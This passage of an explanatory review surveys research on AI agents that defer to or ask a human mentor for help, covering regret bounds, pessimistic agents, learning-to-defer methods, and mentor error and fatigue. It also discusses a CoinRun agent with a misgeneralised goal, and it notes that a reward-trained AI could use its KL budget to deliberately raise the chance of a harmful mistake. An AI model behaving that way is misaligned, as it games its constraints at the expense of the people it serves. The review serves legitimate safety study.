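For two possible actions, Plaut and colleagues prove these limits on the expected regret and the expected number of queries:

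*Regret: O( (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T )*

*Queries: O( T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + D^n) )*

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, *d* is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and *D* is the largest distance between any two inputs. The number σ measures smoothness and drops out in the Littlestone case. The symbol O means the limit holds up to a constant factor. They extend the result to more than two actions by having the agent learn a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

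If *D* stays bounded, the regret and the share of rounds on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as *T* grows. The agent has to know *T* in advance because it requires closer similarity for longer runs.

The improvement is very slow when situations take many numbers to describe. If one number is enough, making the run a million times longer cuts the main factor in the regret limit to a hundredth and the main factor in the query rate to a tenth. With ten numbers, these factors fall by only about 48% and 28%. Cameras and medical scans produce far more than ten numbers, although a good encoding might compress them.

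The regret limit holds for a bad mentor as well as a good one, but it is of little use if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. Plaut and colleagues therefore think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is "almost always safe", meaning one whose chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, not just in one round, is close to 1. If an application has no such mentor, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

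### When the agent's actions change its future

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. A self-driving car also has to reach its destination, and each turn affects which roads it meets next. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that pursue reward in environments where some actions are irreversible. They compare the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then act independently.

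Their proof splits the agent's regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent does reach. To limit the first part, they treat any departure from where the mentor's action would have led as a kind of catastrophe. Each step is worth at most 1 unit of reward, so if the total chance of such a departure over 1,000 steps is 1%, the agent loses at most about 10 units this way on average. An algorithm guaranteed to keep these chances low can therefore earn nearly as much reward as its mentor without being modified.

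The limits on regret and queries now both grow as *T* to the power (2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2), ignoring other factors. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Kosoy's agent can become optimal with a mediocre advisor, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs neither, but it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor.

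Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee for the pessimistic agent uses a more lenient comparison, which covers only situations the agent itself has reached.

In their conclusion, Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Because a mentor may not always be available, they suggest studying agents that learn caution without one. Such an agent might learn from bad but survivable experiences, just as a person might take more care with food after serious food poisoning. They also suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start so that it has less to ask about. The other limitations they discuss concern the agent. In particular, it must measure perfectly how similar two situations are, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

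### Do trained agents notice when they need help?

A small experiment shows how hard this detection can be. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent with goal misgeneralisation, meaning that it had learned a goal that coincided with the intended one during training but not afterwards. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but it could be anywhere in the test levels, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

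The mentor was a second AI rather than a human. Trinh and colleagues trained it by the same method as the first agent, but on levels with the coin in random places, so that it could play the test version. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one time step. The agent earned 10 points in a run if its character reached the coin and none otherwise. It lost no points for asking, but the researchers recorded the percentage of time steps on which it asked. They ran each experiment on 1,000 different levels.

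In the first experiments, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do. The experiments tested five measures of uncertainty, including the probability the agent gave to its most likely action. All five led to better results than no help, even when the agent rarely asked, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and the game had not ended. It seldom asked when it met the coin in an unfamiliar place.

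Next, they trained a separate program to recognise when the game looked different from training, which is closer to the similarity check in Plaut and colleagues' theory. A version that examined the image on the screen barely improved on the uncertainty measures, but one that examined the agent's internal representation of that image did clearly better.

However, an agent that asked for help at random did as well as these anomaly detectors and significantly better than the agents that asked when unsure. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

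Two more programs, trained directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask, did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the mentor playing alone. They were meant to show how much better an agent could do. Training on the test levels would be unrealistic in most applications, since designers rarely have access to the situations an agent will face later.

| What the program could see | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
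|---|---|---|
| The image on the screen | 11.4% of time steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of time steps | 13.4% |

The program given the screen image learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked near ledges, where a wrong jump could carry the character over a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably does not include the coin. During training the agent could succeed by running right, so it did not need to represent the coin. Without that information, it could not tell that the coin was in an unusual place.

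This result comes from one game and one training method, and agents trained on more varied tasks may represent more of their surroundings. But the result shows that a good mentor is not enough if the agent doesn't recognise when to ask. The experiment can't show how well a person would have answered, because the artificial mentor responded instantly and took control for a single time step, which a human player could hardly do. Trinh and colleagues suggest that future agents should ask for help over longer periods, partly because switching control back and forth has drawbacks.

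### What each design assumes

The table below compares the designs on five assumptions about the mentor. Constancy means that the mentor responds to the same situation in the same way over time. Indifference means that the response doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier.

Kosoy's design and both designs by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy depends only on the current situation, which implies both constancy and indifference. Designers could in principle count a mentor's tiredness or trust in the AI as part of the situation, but the agent would then have to observe it. The pessimistic agent allows for a mentor who changes, as long as one of its mentor-models describes how the mentor changes.

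| Design | Competence | Constancy | Indifference to the agent's behaviour | Availability | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | None for the theorems; for safety, the mentor must never cause the catastrophe | Not required, if a mentor-model describes the changes | Not required, if a mentor-model describes the reaction | Answers every query | No charge; the chance of asking falls to zero |
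| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enters a trap; takes an optimal action with probability above ε | Same probabilities each time a state recurs | Required | Answers every query | No charge; a separate limit on the number of delegations |
| Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help | None for the theorem; "almost always safe" for high-stakes use | Same action each time an input recurs, under one rule from a known class | Required | Answers every query | No charge; the share of rounds with a query falls to zero |
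| Safe learning in irreversible environments | None for the theorem; the agent does nearly as well as the mentor | Same action each time a state recurs, under one rule from a known class | Required | Answers every query, though the authors note that a mentor may be absent | No charge; the share of steps with a query falls to zero |
| CoinRun experiments | An AI trained on the test version of the game | The trained AI does not change during the test | The AI does not adapt to the agent | Answers instantly at every time step | No charge; the researchers compare results at equal rates of asking |

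## Do findings on learning to defer apply to these safety designs?

The designs in the last two sections either assume a safe mentor or promise only to do nearly as well as the mentor they have. A system that learns to defer can do better, because it estimates from past cases how often its expert is right and avoids deferring to one who does badly. If agents that ask for help could do the same, designers could assume less about people, but this requires data that a mentor design may not have.

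### How the model learns its expert

Mozannar and Sontag train their system on triples of an input *x*, its true label *y* and the expert's answer *m*. They want as few errors as possible, counting the classifier's on the cases it keeps and the expert's on the rest. This count is hard to minimise directly because a small change to the model usually leaves it the same. They therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother measure that leads to the same decisions.

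The model gives a score to each possible answer and one more score to deferring, written ⊥. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares, *p*, that add up to 1. The system defers if no answer has a larger share than ⊥. For one training case, the loss is

*L = −log p(y) − c × log p(⊥),*

where *c* is 1 if the expert's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first term shrinks as the share of the true answer grows. The second shrinks as the defer share grows, but it counts only when the expert was right.

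Suppose an X-ray shows a tumour, so its true label is "abnormal". The model currently gives a share of 0.4 to "abnormal", 0.4 to "normal" and 0.2 to deferring. If the radiologist spotted the tumour, the loss is 0.92 + 1.61 = 2.53. If she missed it, the loss is only 0.92. Training then moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to these figures:

| Score | Radiologist was right | Radiologist was wrong |
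|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Normal | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Defer | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The defer score rises most on cases the radiologist got right and falls on cases she got wrong, where the model instead learns more about the right answer.

Over many similar cases, these changes balance out. If the expert is right with probability *a*, the defer share settles at *a*/(1 + *a*), and each answer's share settles at its probability divided by 1 + *a*. In the earlier example, the model gave its best answer a probability of 0.80. If the radiologist is right 85% of the time, the defer share is 0.46 and the best answer's share is 0.43, so the system defers. If the radiologist is right 72% of the time, the shares are 0.42 and 0.47, so the model answers. Minimising the surrogate loss therefore produces the ideal rule for deferring.

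That proof assumes a model flexible enough to represent any function. Simple models can fail badly. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that even when some pair of linear classifier and rejector would make no errors, no fast method can be sure of finding a pair noticeably better than a coin flip. Their result assumes that a widely held belief about the limits of computing is true.

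Designers can also reduce the weight of the first term on cases the expert got right, so that training focuses on the cases the expert got wrong. In a simulation with a very simple model, removing the term on the cases the expert got right made Mozannar and Sontag's system 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained the classifier separately. A classifier trained this way has learned little about the cases it passes to the expert, so it would be a poor substitute if the expert were unavailable.

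### What happens to a poor expert

If an expert is never right on some type of case, the model stops deferring to that expert on those cases and answers them itself. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, simulated experts of very different quality and included a group of cases on which the model could only guess. Their system deferred on every case in that group when the expert was right 95% of the time, and on none when the expert was right 1% of the time.

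A poor expert can still lower a system's accuracy if the system has not learned well enough when to defer. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, simulated experts who always recognised some of ten types of object in small photographs and were always wrong about the others. The classifier alone was right 76.3% of the time. All four versions of the deferral system beat it by 9.3 to 12.9 percentage points when the experts knew eight types, but did worse than it by 0.9 to 12.3 points when the experts knew only two.

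The ideal rule could not have lost accuracy this way, because it would have left the classifier every case it handled better. The two versions that started from a model of the average expert lost about 12 points, while the two that distinguished between experts lost much less.

### When the expert is new

Hospitals hire new doctors, and an AI agent may likewise get a mentor nobody has observed before. Most deferral systems would need retraining for each new person. Tailor and colleagues instead train one system on many experts. When a new expert arrives, the system uses a context set, a small number of cases with true labels that the expert has already answered. A doctor could supply one by diagnosing some old images before her shift. The main image experiments used 50 or 140 cases per expert.

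One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so a doctor who is weak overall can still receive the cases she handles well. However, the method assumes that new experts come from the same population as those in training, for instance because they hold similar qualifications.

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, tested what happens when they do not. In one test with images of eight types of blood cell, each simulated expert always recognised one type. For the other seven, the expert gave the right answer 20% of the time and otherwise guessed. The table shows accuracy averaged over every share of deferred cases, from none to all.

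| Method | Expert on deferred cases, familiar speciality | Expert on deferred cases, new speciality | Whole system, familiar speciality | Whole system, new speciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population method | 70% | 34% | 82% | 65% |
| Expert-agnostic method | 76% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

When experts had specialities not seen in training, the population method chose which cases to defer no better than a system that ignored who the expert was. Strong and colleagues suspect that it treated each new expert like the most similar one from training. The problem was much smaller when experts had similar skills. When they had an 80% chance of answering correctly outside their speciality, the whole system's accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%.

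The expert-agnostic method estimates an expert's accuracy separately for each type of case. If the expert was right on *t* out of *n* cases, the estimate is (*t* + 1)/(*n* + 2). During training, the method subtracts one standard deviation to allow for uncertainty. Nine right answers out of ten give an estimate of 0.83, or 0.73 after the subtraction, while 90 out of 100 give 0.89, or 0.86 after the subtraction. The system therefore has less reason to defer to an expert with a short record than to one with a long record and the same success rate.

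These tallies can be rough. According to Strong and colleagues' formula, about 740 cases of one type are enough to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The formula is conservative, but the blood-cell experts supplied only 120 cases across all eight types.

Ramgolam and colleagues reduced the amount of expert data needed for training. With 100 labelled answers from each expert, the two best versions of their method reached about 89% accuracy on the photographs. The method requires the initial answers to show that each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on any given kind of input. A few careless mistakes in such a small sample can do disproportionate damage. Local generalisation, the assumption behind Plaut and colleagues' agents, is similarly vulnerable to isolated mistakes.

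### Simulated experts

All four studies with results described above (Mozannar and Sontag; Tailor and colleagues; Strong and colleagues; Ramgolam and colleagues) used simulated experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also used them in its synthetic tests, with three experts whose availability or skills could change. Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers.

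The cases were mostly real. Mozannar and Sontag used photographs, tweets and chest X-rays, and Tailor and colleagues used photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Strong and colleagues used four sets of medical images, and Ramgolam and colleagues used photographs, pictures of clothing and traffic signs. Strong and colleagues say that no suitable data with several real experts is available because of privacy and practical difficulties, and that simulating experts lets them control how much the experts' skills differ.

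In most of these experiments, the simulated expert's chance of being right depended only on the type of case. Such an expert is as good at recognising a cat in a blurred photograph as in a clear one. A real person may well struggle with the same blurred photograph that confuses the model, so the simulations probably make deferring look more useful than it would be with real people.

The most realistic expert was the one Mozannar and Sontag based on crowdworkers' labels, because it made more errors on images that people had found difficult. The best deferral system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.2% for this expert alone, with the model answering about half the images itself. A simpler system, which trained the classifier and its model of the expert separately, reached 95.1%. The best system's gain is much smaller than those in Ramgolam and colleagues' photograph experiment, although an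 expert this accurate also left less room for improvement. Even this expert combined the answers of about fifty people per image and did not reproduce any one person's habits or bad days.

The researchers also weakened some of the models so that the expert would have something to contribute. Mozannar and Sontag used a classifier with 90.5% accuracy on the photographs, although a larger one with better training could reach 96.2%. Ramgolam and colleagues chose a small network because a nearly perfect classifier would have made deferral trivial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that is better than its expert at almost everything.

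The simulations show that a system can learn to work around an expert whose errors follow a stable pattern. How much this helps an agent with a human mentor depends on four differences between the two settings.

### Without true labels

The surrogate loss requires the true label, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the expert was right. For an X-ray, the label might come from a biopsy. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest that it could also come from a panel of three or more radiologists, while a different radiologist acts as the expert.

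An agent that asks an engineer whether to open a valve often has no label for the correct decision. If she leaves the valve shut and nothing happens, nobody finds out whether opening it would have been safe. Plaut and colleagues' agents never observe rewards either. Cohen and Hutter's agent does, so it can learn that a mentor is inefficient, but it can learn little from rewards during uneventful operation about how the mentor would handle a rare disaster.

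It still makes sense to compare the agent and the mentor in each kind of situation, but the evidence for the comparison is missing. Designers could get some of it by testing mentors in simulated emergencies where the right action is known, much as airlines test pilots. These tests would cover only the emergencies that the designers had thought of.

### When one error is fatal

Learning to defer minimises the average loss from errors, and designers can weight some errors more heavily than others. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula, for example, lets them count a missed tumour as 100 times worse than a false alarm. Findings about weighting serious errors more heavily can therefore apply to these safety designs, as long as designers can give each of those errors a finite weight.

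The ideal rule can carry over too. If decisions in one round don't affect later rounds, choosing whoever is less likely to cause a catastrophe in each round also gives the best chance of avoiding one over all rounds. But that chance may still be poor. Suppose the agent has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round and the mentor has a 0.1% chance. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent acting alone has a 14% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and always deferring raises that to 37%. Deferring is the better choice here, but the rule doesn't include the option of abandoning the task when both are too dangerous.

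Montreuil makes a related criticism that current methods often don't guarantee that each decision will be reliable, even though a single mistake can be unacceptable in medicine or driving.

A system that does well on average can also concentrate its errors on certain cases. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with tweets, a classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive or hateful more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. When one deferral method combined the classifier with a simulated expert whose own gap was only 0.03, the system's gap rose to 0.449. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not produce a significantly smaller gap. Accurate and fairly even-handed experts do not guarantee an accurate and even-handed system, so designers would have to check the combined system for dangerous errors as well as the experts.

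### When nobody has measured the mentor

A context set gives a deferral system some evidence about a new expert. Without one, Tailor and colleagues' system decided nearly 99% of cases without deferring, which they call a safe decision. Deferring so rarely is reasonable if the classifier has a good record and a wrong answer does limited harm.

The pessimistic agent, by contrast, hands over even to a mentor it knows nothing about when none of its own actions looks safe. Each default relies on an assumption the designers made in advance, about the classifier in one case and the mentor in the other. So the advice to keep cases away from an unknown expert doesn't apply to an agent whose own best action may be catastrophic.

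In a mentor design, a context set could still help with ordinary skills. Fifty or a hundred test cases may show which of two mentors drives better in traffic, but not whether either is safe enough for a long run without catastrophe. If a mentor handles 300 independent test cases without an error, the designers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the risk of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is below 1%, they would need about 300,000 independent cases without a catastrophe.

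### When the mentor sets the standard

A deferral system scores the expert's answer against the truth, whereas Plaut and colleagues' designs use the mentor's choices as the standard.

If designers use the mentor's answer as the true label in the surrogate loss, *c* is always 1 because the mentor always appears to be right. The defer share settles at one half, and no answer can have a larger share. The system therefore always defers, however much data it collects and however bad the mentor is. If it can predict the mentor's answer with certainty, the shares are equal, and answering for itself would give the same result. None of the findings about avoiding weak experts apply in this case.

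The agents designed by Cohen and Hutter and by Kosoy also pursue reward, which gives them a standard other than the mentor, but they still rely on the mentor for safety. The findings on weak experts therefore apply mainly to how well these agents pursue reward, and hardly at all to the decisions their safety depends on.

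## What happens when the mentor makes mistakes?

Suppose an engineer serves as an agent's mentor, and each decision she makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Kosoy's theorem does not cover her, because it requires an advisor who never enters a trap. The theorems by Cohen and Hutter and by Plaut and colleagues can still hold with her as the mentor, but they guarantee much less safety than they would with a perfect one.

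### Matching a mentor who is not safe enough

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for avoiding catastrophe compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor is an engineer with a 0.9999 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, the engineer's chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. An agent with zero regret may therefore still have a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

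The same arithmetic gives the chance of catastrophe for other mentors and other lengths of run:

| Mentor's risk per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Plaut and colleagues point out that their limits include rates of convergence, so designers can at least calculate how quickly an agent with an unsafe mentor becomes unsafe itself. That suggests keeping runs short, since the engineer has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over 100 steps.

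However, the limit on regret is weakest for short runs, which leaves more room for the agent's errors. If a single number describes each situation, the main factor in that limit is 0.22 for a run of 100 steps and falls to 0.01 only for a run of a million. But a longer run also gives the mentor more chances to make mistakes. For her total risk of causing a catastrophe to stay below 1% over a million steps, her risk at each step could be no more than about 1 in 100 million.

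### Mistakes that set a precedent

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem limits the chance that the agent causes a new kind of event, but it doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses. If an engineer serving as the mentor has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a disaster on each query, the chance that she causes at least one over 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%.

Raising the pessimism level β does not reduce this figure and may increase it. In the earlier example, a β of 0.99999 limited the agent's own chance of causing the event to 1%. A β of 0.999999 would lower that limit to 0.1%, but a more pessimistic agent would probably ask for help more often. If the number of queries doubled to 2,000, the engineer's chance of causing a disaster would rise to 18%. Cohen and Hutter's suggestion that the mentor choose the first *N* actions also gives the mentor more opportunities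 to make a mistake. With an *N* of 10,000, the engineer would have a 63% chance of causing a disaster before the agent had chosen anything.

The number of queries may also depend on how predictable the mentor is. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post that introduced the pessimistic imitator, one commenter sketches a simpler imitator that asks for help when the hypotheses for and against an action have similar weights. Suppose all the dangerous hypotheses together start with *r* times the weight of the true one. The imitator then makes roughly *r* queries if the human always answers the same question the same way. A second commenter expects roughly *r*² queries if the human's answers are partly random.

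With an *r* of 100, that would mean about 100 queries for a predictable human and 10,000 for an unpredictable one. At the engineer's error rate, the chance of a disaster would be 1% in the first case and 63% in the second. These are rough figures from an informal discussion, and the second commenter thinks *r* might well be 2^100 or more, in which case even a nearly perfect mentor would be bound to err. The sketch also assumes that asking the human never makes safe behaviour unsafe, although its author concedes that this "can and should be questioned".

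A mentor's mistake can also weaken the agent's later caution. The proof of the precedent theorem relies on μ_E, the hypothesis that rewards will be zero forever once the event *E* has happened. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards are always above zero, so if the mentor causes *E*, the next reward would disprove μ_E and the agent would discard it. They do not discuss this case, but their proof implies that the agent would lose this reason to avoid *E*.

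The agent may still learn from its rewards that *E* was bad. If an explosion halves a plant's output, and reward depends on output, the agent has a reason to prevent another explosion. But if the engineer releases a toxic chemical into a river and output doesn't change, the agent's rewards won't discourage it from doing the same.

The theorem can still give some protection against a repeat, because "a second release" is also an event that has never happened, but the constant is smaller. Suppose describing a second release takes three extra bits of program, and each bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. The 99% guarantee from the earlier example would then fall to 92%. With seven extra bits, there would be no guarantee.

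### A person who might do almost anything

Cohen and Hutter also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action the mentor would never take. How much this rules out depends on the mentor. A very careful engineer might have no chance of opening a certain valve during a fire, but a careless one might do almost anything with some small probability, and then the theorem rules out almost nothing. It doesn't exclude a one-in-a-billion slip any more than a daily habit, because neither has a probability of exactly zero.

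Kosoy's result has a similar weakness. In an online discussion, Cohen asked whether the agent's chance of entering a trap would have no limit if the advisor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering it. Kosoy confirmed that it would have none, because the paper assumes that the advisor has zero chance of taking an unsafe action. Kosoy added that the result would be easy to extend to advisors whose chance of taking an unsafe action is far smaller than ε, their minimum chance of taking an optimal one.

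Cohen wanted a limit on the ratio between the agent's risk and the advisor's, because designers do not know how likely an advisor is to enter each trap. Kosoy had no such limit, but described a weaker relationship from a related design. In that design, the advisor's chance of an unsafe action is at most about e^(−*b*) on each round, and the agent's chance over *H* rounds is at most about *H*^(2/3)/*b*.

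To lower the agent's limit to 1% over 1,000 rounds, *b* would have to be about 10,000. The advisor's chance of an unsafe action would then have to be less than one in a number with more than 4,000 digits. Kosoy explained that an agent meant to perform nearly as well as possible needs stronger assumptions than one that only imitates its advisor.

Cohen and colleagues limit an AI's KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator, which discourages rare actions without forbidding them. This limit keeps the AI cautious when it is unsure how a person would behave, but protects less against mistakes the person actually makes.

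Suppose the imitator matches a person exactly, and the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally making a certain mistake. An AI that makes the mistake on purpose uses 9.2 nats of its KL budget, which fits within the smaller budget of 10 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. With a budget of only 1 nat, the AI could still raise the probability of the mistake from 0.01% to about 15%. An AI trained for reward has an incentive to do this whenever the mistake would increase its reward.

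### Random slips and systematic errors

A mentor can make random slips, which depart from what they would usually do in the same situation, or systematic errors, which they make every time. Designers can reduce random slips, but not systematic errors, by asking the mentor again.

Suppose two doctors each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. One makes mistakes at random on a tenth of the questions, while the other always gets the same tenth wrong. If an agent asks every question five times and takes the majority answer, the first doctor's error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%, while the second doctor's stays at 10%. The improvement requires the first doctor's mistakes to be independent, but someone who hears the same question five times in a row may repeat her first answer.

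The agent has to collect these answers before anyone acts. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor's choice takes effect at once, so a single slip can cause the disaster. If the engineer's mistakes were all independent slips, following the majority of three answers would reduce the risk over 1,000 decisions from 9.5% to about 0.003%. The agent would need 3,000 answers and time to wait for them.

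Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes a mentor who never makes mistakes. In practice, an occasional wrong answer could slightly lower the weight their algorithm gives the correct policy, but later answers would make up for it.

Random slips average out in the algorithm's weights, but the algorithm never deletes the answers it stores from unfamiliar situations. If a driver once overtakes by mistake in such a situation, the car will later overtake in similar conditions without asking the driver whenever its current policy recommends it.

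More data does not help when the mentor makes a systematic error. An agent that learns only from the mentor's answers will become more certain of what the mentor would do, and its prediction will be correct even though the action is wrong.

### Is it a mistake or a preference?

An agent could try to do what its mentor would do if she made no mistakes, but it would have to know which of her actions are mistakes. Suppose an engineer always leaves a relief valve open after shutting down a plant. She may want it open, or she may want it shut and forget to close it every time. An agent that only watches her cannot tell which is true, because she would behave the same way in either case.

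The problem is general, because any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. Someone who perfectly maximises a goal acts just like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve the problem.

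Simplicity helps little here because changing "she maximises this goal" to "she minimises its opposite" makes a description only slightly longer. "She wants to do whatever she does" may even be shorter than a true account of the mentor's goals and lapses.

Random slips can also be hard to distinguish from deliberate choices. In Cohen and colleagues' simulated travel agency, the employee chose restaurants partly at random because her clients liked variety. An agent that treated her less common choices as slips and always recommended her favourite would have driven clients away.

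Designers can resolve the ambiguity by making an assumption about how people err, for instance that they are much less likely to make a mistake when the consequences would be severe. They cannot confirm such an assumption by watching the mentor. Instead, they can use other evidence, such as what happens after the mentor answers.

### Learning to correct an expert

An expert who is consistently wrong may still be useful to an agent that can see outcomes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A system that has to use the forecast unchanged might do better to ignore it, but one that has learned the size of the error can subtract it.

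On each round, their system makes its own prediction, *h*, and either uses it or pays a fee for one expert's answer, *M*. It chooses a correction function, Δ, before it sees the answer. The final prediction is then

*M + Δ(M − h).*

Montreuil and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. The system's own prediction is 0, so its squared error is always 0.09. The expert's answer is too high by 0.2 + 0.1*x*, where *x* is a number between −1 and 1 that everyone can see. When *x* is 1, the expert's squared error is also 0.09, so consulting the expert doesn't improve on the system's own prediction. But if the system subtracts 0.2 + 0.1*x* from the expert's answer, the result is always exactly right.

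The system has to learn how to correct an expert's answers while it is deciding whether to ask that expert, so the expert looks worse at first than they will once the correction is complete. If the system stopped asking because of these early results, it would get no more answers from that expert to learn from. To prevent this, it gives a bonus to experts whose corrected answers it cannot yet assess well. It also gives less weight to results from kinds of situation it has rarely seen.

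In the experiments, the correction was a cubic function of the difference between the expert's answer and the system's prediction. The system fits one correction to each expert and another to all experts together, and blends the two according to how well each has worked. The shared correction gives the system a starting point for new experts.

Montreuil and colleagues compare their system with an ideal one that already knows all the relevant probabilities and picks the best expert and correction before seeing the answer. With high probability, their system's total extra loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T* × log(*T* + 1). Going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises this limit about 15-fold, so the limit on the average extra loss per round falls by about 85%. The proof assumes that errors are limited in size and that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed rule.

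Tests of the system used one artificial data set and weather data from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The comparison methods used experts' answers unchanged. Each method's cost was its average squared error plus fees.

| Data | Cost with corrections | Lowest cost among seven methods without corrections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
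| Jena | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

In these tests, the system asked an expert on every scored round for Jena and Delhi, so its gains there came from using the answers better, not from asking less often. Montreuil and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing when to ask, with the same correction method, and one of these did equally well on three of the four data sets. In another test with the Jena data, they raised the fee to 50 times its original level. The system then asked on 0.1% of rounds, down from 96%, and its advantage almost disappeared.

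These tests used software in place of human experts. The Melbourne experts were simulated sensors, and those for Jena and Delhi were prediction models that no longer changed. Their errors were probably more regular than a tired engineer's. The method removes only the predictable part of an error, so random slips would remain even if it learned to correct that part perfectly.

This method would be much harder to use with a mentor who prevents catastrophes. The system must see the true outcome on every round, even when it asks nobody, and mentor designs often lack this feedback. The method also assumes that asking does not affect the outcome, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. In most mentor designs, asking does affect it, because the mentor's answer is the action the agent takes.

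The mentor's answer may also be hard to correct. An agent can adjust a temperature or a dose by a small amount, but it can only accept or reverse a decision to open a valve. Reversing the decision makes sense if the mentor is wrong more than half the time in some recognisable situation, or if one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other. Reversing decisions does not help with an engineer who makes one unpredictable mistake in 10,000, and overriding her carries its own risks.

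Plaut and colleagues mention that people can sometimes detect close calls, which designers could use as a substitute for the missing outcomes. A driver who regularly brakes too late will have many close calls, and an agent could learn from them to brake earlier. But it could not learn this way about a mistake that causes a disaster the first time anyone makes it.

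## What happens when the human's reliability changes over time?

An agent can learn to correct a mentor's regular errors only while those errors follow the same pattern. But the pattern changes as people tire, recover after a break, improve with practice and hand over to colleagues at the end of a shift, whatever the AI does.

These changes can be large. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) of 197 radiologists at a mammography workshop, where specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. That is an increase from about 173 to about 283 false alarms per 1,000 normal mammograms.

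Mou and colleagues also looked for declines among 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Sharp declines were rare, with eighteen workers losing more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of the session. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the drop. Nine of the eighteen had passed the attention checks, a standard way to catch careless workers.

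### A deferral rule that depends on time

Mou and colleagues adapt the ideal rule for deferring by letting the expert's accuracy depend on the time, *t*:

*Defer when P_t(expert is right | x) ≥ the highest P(answer | x).*

The left side changes over time, but the right side stays the same because the task is assumed not to change. An X-ray, for example, is as hard for the model at noon as at nine.

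Suppose a model is right on 80% of a certain type of image, while a radiologist is right on 90% of them in the morning and 74% in the afternoon. If the two halves of the day are equally busy, her average is 82%, so a system that uses the average sends her every image and gets 82% right. A system that accounts for the time of day sends her the morning's images, uses the model for the afternoon's, and gets 85% right.

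Tracking the radiologist's decline helps only because her accuracy falls below the model's. If it fell from 95% to 85%, she would still be the better choice all day, and tracking it would not change who makes the decision.

Mou and colleagues implement the rule in two ways. The simpler version learns a separate defer score for each position in a sequence of cases, such as the tenth image of a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each case, the network receives the case itself and a record of whether the expert was right on the previous one. During training, this record is available for every case. In use, it is available only for cases the system deferred to the expert, so between deferrals the network keeps using the most recent record.

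### Three tasks with simulated experts

Mou and colleagues used simulated experts in all three of their main tests. The expert's chance of being right at each step depended only on the time, not on how hard the case was.

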